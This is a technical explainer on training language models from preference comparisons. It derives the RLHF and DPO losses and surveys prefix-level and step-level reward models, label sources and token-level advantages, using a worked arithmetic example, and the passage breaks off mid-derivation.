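# Prefix-level and step-level preference models for training language models from comparisons

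## How comparing whole responses trains a language model

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, a person or another model picks the better response in each pair, and training makes the language model more likely to produce responses like the ones picked. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two rounds. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that scores each response. They then use reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training, to push the language model towards responses that score well.

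Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does the same job in one round. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived a loss (the number that training reduces) that developers can compute directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. When they trained models to summarise Reddit posts, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm. However, Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cites several later reports that put reinforcement learning slightly ahead. He still thinks most practitioners should start with DPO or a related method, because these are much simpler to run.

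DPO trains on comparisons between finished responses, but a language model generates a response one token at a time. Several newer methods try to address this mismatch by comparing unfinished responses, and each modifies part of the DPO derivation.

### Tokens, prefixes and a worked pair

An autoregressive language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a single character. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the prompt and the prefix, which is the response written so far. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the prefix, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position.

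Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response of $T$ tokens, $y_i$ for its $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ for the prefix before that token. The chain rule of probability then gives the probability of the whole response as a product:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{T}\pi(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

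The example from here on is a small arithmetic prompt: "Mia has 20 dollars and buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each. How much does she have left?" The prompt received two responses.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars. | The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars. |
| Step 2 | 20 − 12 = 8. | 20 − 12 = 6. |
| Step 3 | Mia has 8 dollars left. | Mia has 6 dollars left. |

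The rejected response goes wrong at a single token, the "6" in step 2. Its first step is correct, and its last step follows correctly from the wrong subtraction. A preference dataset would record only the prompt, the two responses and which one was preferred, not where the error is.

### Turning a verdict into a probability

Judges disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves, so a preference model predicts how likely each verdict is. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every item a score $r$ and passes the difference of two scores through the logistic function:

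$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the correct solution has a score of 2 and the incorrect one a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that the correct solution wins about 82 comparisons in 100. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5.

Adding 100 to both scores leaves the difference at 1.5 and the prediction at 0.82. As Lambert points out, only differences between scores matter in this model, and the DPO derivation depends on this.

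In RLHF and DPO, the items compared are finished responses. The score $r(x,y)$ applies to a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and each pair of responses gives one comparison. Classic RLHF fits the scores by maximum likelihood, adjusting the reward model to make the verdicts in the dataset as probable as possible. This means minimising the average of $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^w)-r(x,y^l)\big)$, where $y^w$ is the response that won and $y^l$ is the one that lost.

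### Reward, minus the cost of drifting

A model that chased the score alone could wander into text on which the reward model is inaccurate, or settle on a single high-scoring answer and repeat it. RLHF therefore charges for distance from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training. The trained model $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, should maximise

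$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the expected reward of responses that the trained model generates. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over those responses. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as those probabilities become more different.

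The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training discourages the model from moving away from the reference model. With a large $\beta$ the model barely changes, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 6*, and with a small one it can over-optimise, which means continuing to raise the score after it stops tracking quality. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

### Four steps to the DPO loss

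The first step solves the objective exactly. Both of its terms are averages over the trained model's responses, so they combine into one average. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This looks like a divergence between $\pi$ and the expression in the denominator. It falls short because that expression does not add up to one over all responses. Dividing it by its own total, the normaliser

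$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

repairs this, at the price of a leftover term $-\log Z(x)$ on which $\pi$ has no influence. A divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimal model is therefore

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For the scores of 2 and 0.5 above and a $\beta$ of 1, the odds of the correct solution against the incorrect one rise by a factor of $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the factor is $e^{15}$, or more than three million.

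The formula is of little direct use because $Z(x)$ sums over every response the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible responses that are exactly twenty tokens long.

The second step reads the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

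The fraction's logarithm is the response's log-ratio. It is positive when the response is more likely under the optimal model than under the reference model, and negative when it is less likely. Apart from the normaliser term, a response's reward is therefore $\beta$ times its log-ratio, which anyone with the two models can compute without a reward model.

The third step replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry model with this expression. The preference probability depends on $r(x,y^w)-r(x,y^l)$, and both rewards now contain the term $\beta\log Z(x)$.

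The fourth step is the cancellation. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both carry the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What survives is the margin, $\beta$ times the chosen response's log-ratio minus $\beta$ times the rejected one's. Putting the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the recorded verdicts yields the DPO loss:

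$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The average is over the pairs in the dataset. The intractable sum cancels only because the two responses share a prompt. Texts that continue different contexts would have different normalisers, which would not generally cancel.

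The result assumes that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. It also assumes that step one optimizes over all possible distributions. A real network has limited parameters and is trained on a limited set of pairs, so it can only approach the optimum.

The gradient of the loss, which tells the training procedure how to change the parameters, is easy to read. Writing $m$ for the margin,

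$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each update, weighted by $\sigma(-m)$, pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. At the start of training the two models are usually identical, so $m$ is 0 and the weight is 0.5. The weight falls towards 0 as the margin grows and rises towards 1 on pairs the model ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate. Each pair has one weight, however long its responses are.

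### Where the tokens enter

Nothing in the four steps required the model to write one token at a time. They treated $\pi(y\mid x)$ as a single distribution over finished responses, as if the model picked a complete text from an enormous list. The chain rule comes in afterwards, when somebody has to compute the loss for an actual language model. It splits each response's log-ratio into a sum of token log-ratios:

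$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{T_w}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w_i\mid y^w_{<i},x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w_i\mid y^w_{<i},x)}-\sum_{i=1}^{T_l}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l_i\mid y^l_{<i},x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l_i\mid y^l_{<i},x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the two responses, which can differ. Both sums are inside the log-sigmoid, $\log\sigma$, so all the token contributions combine into one number before it applies, and a gain on one token can make up for a loss on another.

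In the arithmetic pair, step 1 is the same in both responses and follows the same prompt, so its tokens have the same log-ratios in both and drop out of the margin. The same is true of "20 − 12 =". The first tokens that affect the margin are the "8" and the "6".

Suppose the reference model gives "8" a probability of 0.6 at that point and "6" a probability of 0.1, and that training moves them to 0.8 and 0.02 and leaves the probabilities of all later tokens unchanged. The log-ratios are then about 0.29 and −1.61. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is 0.19, the predicted chance that the correct solution wins is about 0.55, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.60. The wrong digit is now one-fifth as likely, but the loss can still fall much further. For a predicted chance of 0.9, the odds between the two responses would have to shift by a factor of $9^{10}$, roughly 3.5 billion, relative to the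 reference model. That shift can come from any of the tokens after the two texts diverge, including those in the consistent last sentence of the rejected solution.

In *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026) see a discrepancy between the model, which is autoregressive, and the distribution in the derivation, which is not. They propose assuming autoregression before applying the Bradley–Terry model instead of afterward.

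As a point about order alone, this is weaker than it sounds. Every distribution over finite responses obeys the chain rule, so the optimal model of step one has an autoregressive form even if it isn't written that way. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) also derives the DPO loss by assuming token-by-token generation from the start. It gives every token its own reward and puts the sums of those rewards into one Bradley–Terry comparison per pair. In this derivation, a term that depends only on the prompt replaces the normaliser, and it cancels because both responses share that prompt.

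So assuming autoregression early does not by itself produce a new loss. A new loss requires the preference model to compare something other than two finished responses, and there are two main ways to do this.

One approach is to compare the corresponding prefixes of the two responses, position by position. In the example, this would compare "The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars. 20 − 12 = 8" with the same text ending in "6", and each longer pair of prefixes would add another comparison. Oi and colleagues use this approach, which moves the sum outside the log-sigmoid. The other approach is to hold one prefix fixed and compare two continuations of it. Step 1 would then become part of the context, and the comparison would be between "20 − 12 = 8" and "20 − 12 = 6", without the closing sentences.

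The two methods need different labels. Comparing prefixes can reuse the preference label for the finished responses, assuming it also holds for every unfinished version of them. Comparing continuations needs a label for the step itself, so a person or a program first has to find the step where the solution went wrong.

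## Scoring unfinished responses with a separate reward model

The reward model in classic RLHF can take an unfinished response as input, so a developer can check directly how it scores one.

Training a large language model is expensive, so some developers prefer to leave it frozen and use scores for unfinished responses to steer it as it writes. In ARGS, which Khanov and colleagues published in 2024, the language model proposes several likely next tokens, and the reward model scores the prefix that each would produce. The decoder, the program that picks tokens, adds a multiple of that score to the token's log-probability. Other methods do this with longer pieces, such as sentences or reasoning steps.

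### Scores that the loss leaves free

The usual reward-model loss uses only the scores of the two finished responses in each pair. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model that minimises this loss may give a prefix any score. The proof treats a response's score as a sum of token rewards. Training fixes the sum for each finished response, but there are far more token rewards than sums, so many ways of dividing the same sum fit the data equally well while giving prefixes different scores.

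Here are two possible scorings of the arithmetic pair about Mia's pens.

| Text | Scoring A | Scoring B |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chosen response | 2 | 2 |
| Finished rejected response | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prefix ending in "20 − 12 = 8" | 1.5 | −1 |
| Prefix ending in "20 − 12 = 6" | 0.2 | 3 |

Both scorings have the same loss on this pair, $-\log\sigma(1.5)$ or about 0.20, so the loss does not favour either. But they would make a decoder favour different tokens. Suppose again that the language model gives "8" a probability of 0.6 and "6" a probability of 0.1, and that the decoder multiplies each probability by $e$ to the power of the score. "8" then ends up 22 times as likely as "6" with scoring A, while "6" ends up 9 times as likely as "8" with scoring B.

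Rashid and colleagues give a milder example, in which every prefix scores zero and the last token receives the whole reward. Those scores would guide a decoder only in choosing the last token.

The theorem is about what the loss guarantees, and a real network could do better. It scores prefixes and finished responses with the same parameters, so some of what it has learned about finished responses may carry over to prefixes, though most measurements suggest that not much does.

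In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained standard reward models from seven starting checkpoints and tested them on pairs of responses from the same dataset. The models ranked 84 to 94% of the pairs correctly when scoring finished responses, but only 48 to 60% when scoring the first half of each response, where guessing would give 50%. A version of the largest model that Nikulkov trained to score prefixes reached 88.9% on the same first halves, so they did contain information about which response would win.

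In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) found much the same on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons between helpful and harmless assistant replies. Existing reward models scored the opening of the preferred reply higher in 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and in 60% at 50 tokens. Rashid and colleagues also asked two people which of two cut-off summaries looked more promising. The reward model's scores matched their choices 43 to 50% of the time on partial summaries and 80% on complete ones, but the test used only 40 examples across four lengths.

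One contrary result comes from *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), which reports that partial scores predict final scores well. Over 50 prompts, the correlation between them was 0.51 after the first block of text and 0.97 after the third. A rising correlation is expected, because each partial response is compared with its own finished version and shares more text with it after each block. The scores could also correlate across prompts even if the reward model were poor at choosing between two openings for the same prompt, which is what a decoder needs it to do.

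### Copying the verdict onto every prefix

The remedy that Rashid and colleagues propose is to train on prefixes too. For every length $i$, they add a Bradley–Terry loss on the first $i$ tokens of both responses:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(i)}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^w_{\le i})-r(x,y^l_{\le i})\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_{\le i}$ is the prefix up to and including token $i$. When one response is shorter, Rashid and colleagues pad it to the length of the other. The dataset has no preference labels for prefixes, so each pair of prefixes inherits the label of the finished responses. They acknowledge that people would find prefixes hard to compare.

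Training on every prefix would take a lot of compute, so the reward model was trained on a sample of them. On a summarisation task, the average reward of the generated text was 1.64 when there were as many partial pairs as original pairs. It rose to 2.32 when there were 1.5 times as many partial pairs as original pairs, then levelled off as more were added.

They also prove what the scores converge to with unlimited data and a sufficiently expressive reward model. For two prefixes $a$ and $b$ of responses to the same prompt,

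$$\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big)=P\big(y^1\text{ beats }y^2\mid y^1\text{ begins with }a,\;y^2\text{ begins with }b\big)$$

Suppose the dataset contains 100 pairs in which one response begins with $a$ and the other with $b$, and the response beginning with $a$ wins 70 times. The difference between the two scores tends towards $\log(70/30)$, or about 0.85. So the score of a prefix reflects how often responses that began with it won, which depends on whoever wrote the rest of those responses as well as on the prefix.

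Making the network bigger may not make it "sufficiently expressive", because each prefix gets a single score, and single scores can't represent every pattern of wins. Suppose opening A always leads to a mediocre response, opening C always leads to a slightly better one, and opening B leads to an excellent response half the time and a terrible one the other half. B then wins about half of its comparisons with A and about half with C, which would require all three scores to be equal. But C usually beats A, so training can at best find scores that compromise between these results.

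The result also covers prefixes of different lengths, although the loss compares only prefixes of equal length, except when a shorter response has ended and is padded. This mismatch matters little for a decoder that works token by token, because all its candidates have the same length.

### From prefix scores to next-token probabilities

Given these scores, Rashid and colleagues generate text from the policy

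$$\pi(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)=\frac{1}{Z(x,y_{<i})}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)\,e^{r(x,y_{\le i})/\beta}$$

A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs, so a language model is itself a policy. The formula resembles the one for the optimal model in the DPO derivation, but its normaliser can be computed because it sums over possible next tokens rather than all possible responses. In practice, the decoder considers only the ten most likely tokens.

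To see how this relates to RLHF, treat prefixes of exactly $i$ tokens as if they were finished responses. The RLHF objective then has the solution

$$\pi^{(i)}(y_{\le i}\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\le i}\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y_{\le i})/\beta}$$

The same can be done for length $i-1$. Dividing one solution by the other gives

$$\frac{\pi^{(i)}(y_{\le i}\mid x)}{\pi^{(i-1)}(y_{<i}\mid x)}\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)\,e^{\left[r(x,y_{\le i})-r(x,y_{<i})\right]/\beta}$$

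The score $r(x,y_{<i})$ is the same for every candidate next token, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. This leaves the next-token policy above, which is therefore proportional to a ratio of two RLHF policies.

An ordinary next-token probability is also a ratio, but its numerator and denominator come from the same distribution, so the probability of the shorter prefix equals the sum of the probabilities of all its one-token extensions. The policies $\pi^{(i)}$ and $\pi^{(i-1)}$ are solutions to separate problems and generally don't satisfy this equality. The resulting text therefore doesn't follow the distribution that RLHF on finished responses would produce. Computing that distribution's next-token probabilities exactly would require summing over every possible continuation.

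Rashid and colleagues accept the mismatch in exchange for a fast method, and argue that no prefix length is a better basis than another for defining the right policy. But people read finished responses, so the full length seems to be a better basis.

### The experiments of 2024

Rashid and colleagues tested their method, PARGS, with small language models: GPT2-large for summarising Reddit posts, Llama-2-7b for HH-RLHF dialogue, and Zephyr-7B for UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. A different reward model, trained on full responses, scored 100 outputs per method. The table gives average rewards, which are not comparable between columns.

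| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| ARGS (reward model trained on full responses) | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS, always taking the top token | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |
| PARGS, sampling tokens | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of ten responses | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |

ARGS always takes the top-scoring token, so the fairest comparison is with the version of PARGS that does the same. In that comparison, training on prefixes raised the reward on summaries by about 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.2 on each score, but made no difference on dialogue. On dialogue, even the sampling version of PARGS was significantly better than only one other method, unguided sampling.

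The results were similar when GPT-4 was the judge. It preferred PARGS to ARGS in 73% of summary comparisons but in only 49% of dialogue comparisons, and another 11% of the dialogue comparisons were ties.

Guidance also added fairly little computation for the larger models. Scoring ten candidates per token added about half the computation of running Llama-2-7b, while generating ten complete responses and keeping the best adds nine times the computation of generating one. With the much smaller GPT2-large, the reward model added more than four times the computation of running the language model.

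### When a good opening loses

In the arithmetic pair, step 1 is identical in both responses, so the two prefixes have the same score. An inherited label does no harm there because the upward and downward pushes on that score cancel.

Suppose the rejected response had instead opened with "Four pens at 3 dollars each cost 12 dollars." This is just as correct, but the prefixes now differ from the first token. If the opening is twelve tokens long, training makes twelve comparisons in which correct text counts as the loser before it reaches the comparison that contains the wrong digit. While the scores are still equal, all these comparisons have the same weight of 0.5.

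Some of this averages out. If the two wordings win equally often across the dataset, their scores end up equal. But suppose a weaker language model wrote most of the responses with the second wording and often made mistakes later in them, so that these responses won only 30 of 100 comparisons. The second wording's score then settles about 0.85 below the first's, and more data of the same kind would not close the gap. A decoder using these scores would steer a better language model away from a good opening because of mistakes the better model might not make.

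Xie and colleagues measured how often inherited labels match which prefix readers would prefer, using GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in place of human readers. Agreement was below 45% at 5 tokens and still below 65% at 50. So for very short prefixes, the label gives almost no information about which text looks better.

One alternative is to give credit for the good part of a failed response. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) does this in reinforcement learning. It finds the first incorrect step with a process reward model, which scores reasoning steps one by one. Rewarding every token before that step led the language model to write more steps, and shortening the rewarded stretch reduced this problem.

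### Labels from sampling, search, judges and people

Developers who don't want to copy the final verdict to unfinished text need another source of labels for it. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates value labels, which estimate how likely a step is to lead to a correct answer, from correctness labels, which concern whether the step itself is correct. The two can differ. In the arithmetic problem, "20 − 12 = 6" is incorrect, but a capable model might notice the error and still reach 8.

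| Source of the label | What the label means | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited verdict | The response containing this prefix won or lost | Nothing beyond the original comparison | Counts good openings of losing responses as bad, and the reverse |
| Continuation sampling | The share of sampled continuations that reach the right answer | Many generations per prefix, and an answer that a program can check | Chance variation, lucky answers, and dependence on the model that writes the continuations |
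| Search-based pairs | One next step led to right answers more often than another | A search through many partial solutions to each problem | The errors of sampling, though only the order of two steps has to be right |
| Model judge | Another model's opinion of a step or passage | Calls to a capable model | The judge's own mistakes and biases |
| Human step label | A person's opinion of a step | Slow, skilled work | Slips and disagreements, and a correct step may still lead nowhere |

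Math-Shepherd (Wang et al., 2023) popularized continuation sampling for training process reward models. The method takes a solution up to the end of some step, has a language model finish it $N$ times, and counts the completions, $K$, that reach the known answer. The step's label is the ratio $K/N$, which can be converted to a yes-or-no label with a stricter or looser cut-off.

The ratio only estimates a prefix's true success rate. If that rate is 50% and $N$ is 16, $K$ falls between 4 and 12 about 98% of the time, so the same prefix could get a label of 0.3 on one run and 0.7 on another.

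In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on the success count itself. Their network outputs an estimated success rate and a second number for how certain the estimate is. The loss is the negative log of the probability, given these two numbers, of exactly $K$ successes in $N$ tries. An estimate that is far from the observed rate receives a larger loss when the network is confident, because an uncertain estimate spreads probability over a wider range of counts.

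Li and colleagues then used the reward model to pick one of 16 candidate solutions on four reasoning benchmarks. Average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with a reward model trained on the plain ratio, depending on the starting model. Their selection rule also penalised solutions with many uncertain steps, so the gain cannot be attributed to the new loss alone.

The computation adds up quickly, since a ten-step solution with 16 continuations per step needs 160 extra generations. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes this kind of estimation as computationally demanding even for the simpler task of choosing points in failed solutions from which to continue training. In that paper, cutting every failed solution at a fixed fraction of its length worked almost as well, with an average accuracy of 43.9 to 44.3%, compared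 with 44.5% using estimation. That shortcut would not work for labelling, because a training label has to be correct for its particular prefix.

rStar-Math, by Guan and colleagues (2025), reuses the results of search to train a reward model. Its search program builds a tree of partial solutions and estimates each step's quality by how often it leads to a correct answer. Guan and colleagues considered these estimates too imprecise to use as exact scores but good enough to separate strong steps from weak ones. They therefore trained a "process preference model" on pairs of steps, with a highly rated step as the winner and a poorly rated one as the loser. Except at the final answer, both steps in a pair follow the same earlier steps, so neither can win because of a better beginning.

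Model judges and human annotators can assess a step without finishing the solution. Nikulkov considers human annotation too laborious for the amount of data modern training uses. He also notes that judge labels depend on costly, often proprietary models and can be no better than the judge.

ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the first wrong step of a mathematical solution, gives a rough idea of how much step labels help. Nikulkov's 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained only on the correctness of final answers, scored 44.9 out of 100. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on PRM800K, a set of human step labels, scored 56.5, and a second, whose step labels came largely from another language model, scored 73.5. However, two models with step labels and the same Llama base as Nikulkov's scored only 28.4 and 26.6. The scores therefore depend on more than the label source,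 and the models also differ in their training data.

### Training partial and full scores to agree

Xie and colleagues start from a property they call score consistency, which means that whenever a reward model scores one response at least as high as another, it also scores each prefix of the first at least as high as the corresponding prefix of the second. They argue that with such a model, a decoder that keeps choosing the highest-scoring prefix would arrive at the highest-scoring response.

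Taken literally, the property is too strict. Suppose opening A can lead to either a better or a worse response than opening B does. A must then score at least as high as B to be consistent with the better response, and no higher than B to be consistent with the worse one, so their scores must be equal. Most openings can end well or badly, so full consistency would give the decoder tied scores almost everywhere. It makes more sense to measure how often the property holds than to require that it always hold.

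Their training method, SP-PRM, uses inherited labels but filters them. A second reward model, trained on full responses, scores both prefixes in a pair, and the method discards the pair if the scores contradict the inherited label. It gives the remaining pairs more weight when the gap between the two scores is larger. A gap of 0.2 gives a weight of about 1.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 5.2.

Xie and colleagues use experiments to justify relying on a reward model trained on full responses despite the theorem. Such models agreed with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 on more than 65% of prefix pairs at every length tested.

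The filter was essential. The table shows how often GPT-4 rated responses to HH-RLHF prompts at least as good as those of the unguided Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Search method | Original reward model | Inherited labels, unfiltered | Inherited labels, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at a time (ARGS) | 52.7% | 47.7% | 55.3% |
| Beam search over chunks of text | 66.0% | 62.0% | 70.3% |
| Best of 64 responses | 70.3% | 66.0% | 75.0% |

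Training the reward model on prefixes with unfiltered labels made it worse than not training on prefixes. This is consistent with Rashid and colleagues' finding that, on the same dialogue data, inherited labels brought no gain over ARGS when both methods took the top token. The clear gain they found was on summaries, so inherited labels may suit some kinds of text better than others.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, token-by-token guidance with the original reward model lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 61.5% to 55.0%. SP-PRM brought it back to 61.0%, still no better than using no guidance. With beam search over chunks, SP-PRM raised accuracy from 65.5% to 68.0%.

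The measured change in consistency was small. At 5 tokens, the trained reward models ranked the prefixes in the same order as the finished responses in a little over 55% of pairs, compared with 57% for the existing models. At 50 tokens, they did so in at most about 65% of pairs, compared with 60%.

Nikulkov's method doesn't copy the verdict at all. It keeps the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on finished responses and adds a penalty that pulls each prefix score towards the score that the model gives the finished response:

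$$\sum_{i<T}\big(r(x,y_{\le i})-r(x,y)\big)^2$$

Training treats the final score in this expression as a fixed target, so that the prefixes don't distort it. The average minimizes squared error, so the best score for a prefix is the expected final score. If half the responses that start with a prefix score 2 and the other half score 0.5, the prefix should score 1.25. A second penalty pulls each prefix score towards the score one token later, which reduces the noise.

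As with inherited labels, the result depends on the source of the continuations, and Nikulkov notes that it measures the expected outcome rather than the quality of the prefix itself. But this method no longer counts a good prefix as simply a loss each time its full response loses narrowly.

Accuracy on half-responses rose from 52 to 74% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 60 to 89% for the 32-billion-parameter one, with almost no change on finished responses. The 1.7-billion-parameter model improved only from 52 to 58% on half-responses.

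The results also depended heavily on the data. A Llama-based model trained and tested on HH-RLHF reached 66%, while one trained on Skywork, the dataset behind the main results, reached only 58% when tested on HH-RLHF. Some of the 89% probably comes from patterns specific to the Skywork pairs. Nikulkov also checked the scores and found that they only approximated true expectations.

In one example, a response listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers contains a 10 where an 8 should be. The standard model's score jumps around throughout the list, while the retrained model's score drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers over the correct numbers that follow.

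Nikulkov used the retrained model for reinforcement learning with PPO, which normally trains a separate value network to predict the final reward from each prefix. Using the retrained model as both reward model and value network, without further training, cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. A variant with a small trainable add-on for the value estimates produced a language model about as good as one from ordinary PPO. In comparisons scored by a judge model, the variant's responses won 33.7% of the time and ordinary PPO's won 34.3%.

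## What whole-response training already assigns to each token

A reward model that learns only from finished responses can give a prefix almost any score. A language model trained with DPO on the same comparisons is more constrained, because its next-token probabilities must sum to one at every position. In theory, this constraint determines how much each token contributes to a response's score.

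### Writing as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a decision process, in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the prefix, the action is the next token, and the new state is the same text with that token added. An end-of-text token finishes the process. The current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state, and the model never returns to an earlier state because the text only grows. Apart from the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the reward in classic RLHF is zero until the last token, when the reward model scores the finished response.

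Write $s$ for a state and $a$ for a token. The value $V(s)$ is the reward to expect from $s$ onwards if a given policy writes the rest. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the reward to expect if the next token is $a$ and the policy carries on from there. The advantage is the difference between them:

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

In the earlier arithmetic problem, the reference model gives "8" a probability of 0.6 after "20 − 12 =". Suppose every response with "8" here gets a final score of 2, and every other response gets 0.5. The value is then $0.6\times 2+0.4\times 0.5=1.4$.

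| Next token | Reference probability | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| Anything else | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.9 |

The advantages average to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities. The correct digit has an advantage of only 0.6 because the policy was already likely to write it.

Once the "6" is there, the value is 0.5, and the closing sentence "Mia has 6 dollars left" can't lower it any further. The tokens in that sentence have an advantage of zero, so only the wrong digit has a negative advantage. This assumes that the model never recovers. If it sometimes corrected the mistake, the text ending in "6" would have a value above 0.5, and whichever later token removed the last chance of a correction would also have a negative advantage.

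### Log-ratios as advantages

With RLHF's charge for drifting included, the value of a state becomes the most that any model could earn from there in reward minus that charge. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues take the solution to this problem from earlier work on reinforcement learning. With $s'$ for the state after adding $a$, and a value of zero once the response has ended, it is

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+V^*(s'),\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

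$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\left[Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)\right]/\beta}$$

(They include a reference-model term in their Q-values. Leaving it out gives the same policy.)

The formula for $V^*$ gives a kind of average weighted towards the best tokens, and the weighting is stronger when $\beta$ is small. In the example, the plain average is 1.4, while the formula gives 1.63 when $\beta$ is 1 and 1.95 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

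Taking the logarithm of the policy formula and substituting for $Q^*$ gives the central result:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s)$$

So $\beta$ times a token's log-ratio is its advantage, which is any immediate reward for the token plus the change in the value of the rest of the response. With a $\beta$ of 1, the optimal model raises the probability of "8" from 0.6 to 0.87 and lowers that of "6" from 0.1 to 0.03. The log-ratios are 0.37 (2 − 1.63) and −1.13 (0.5 − 1.63).

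Now add this up over a whole response. Every intermediate state's value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

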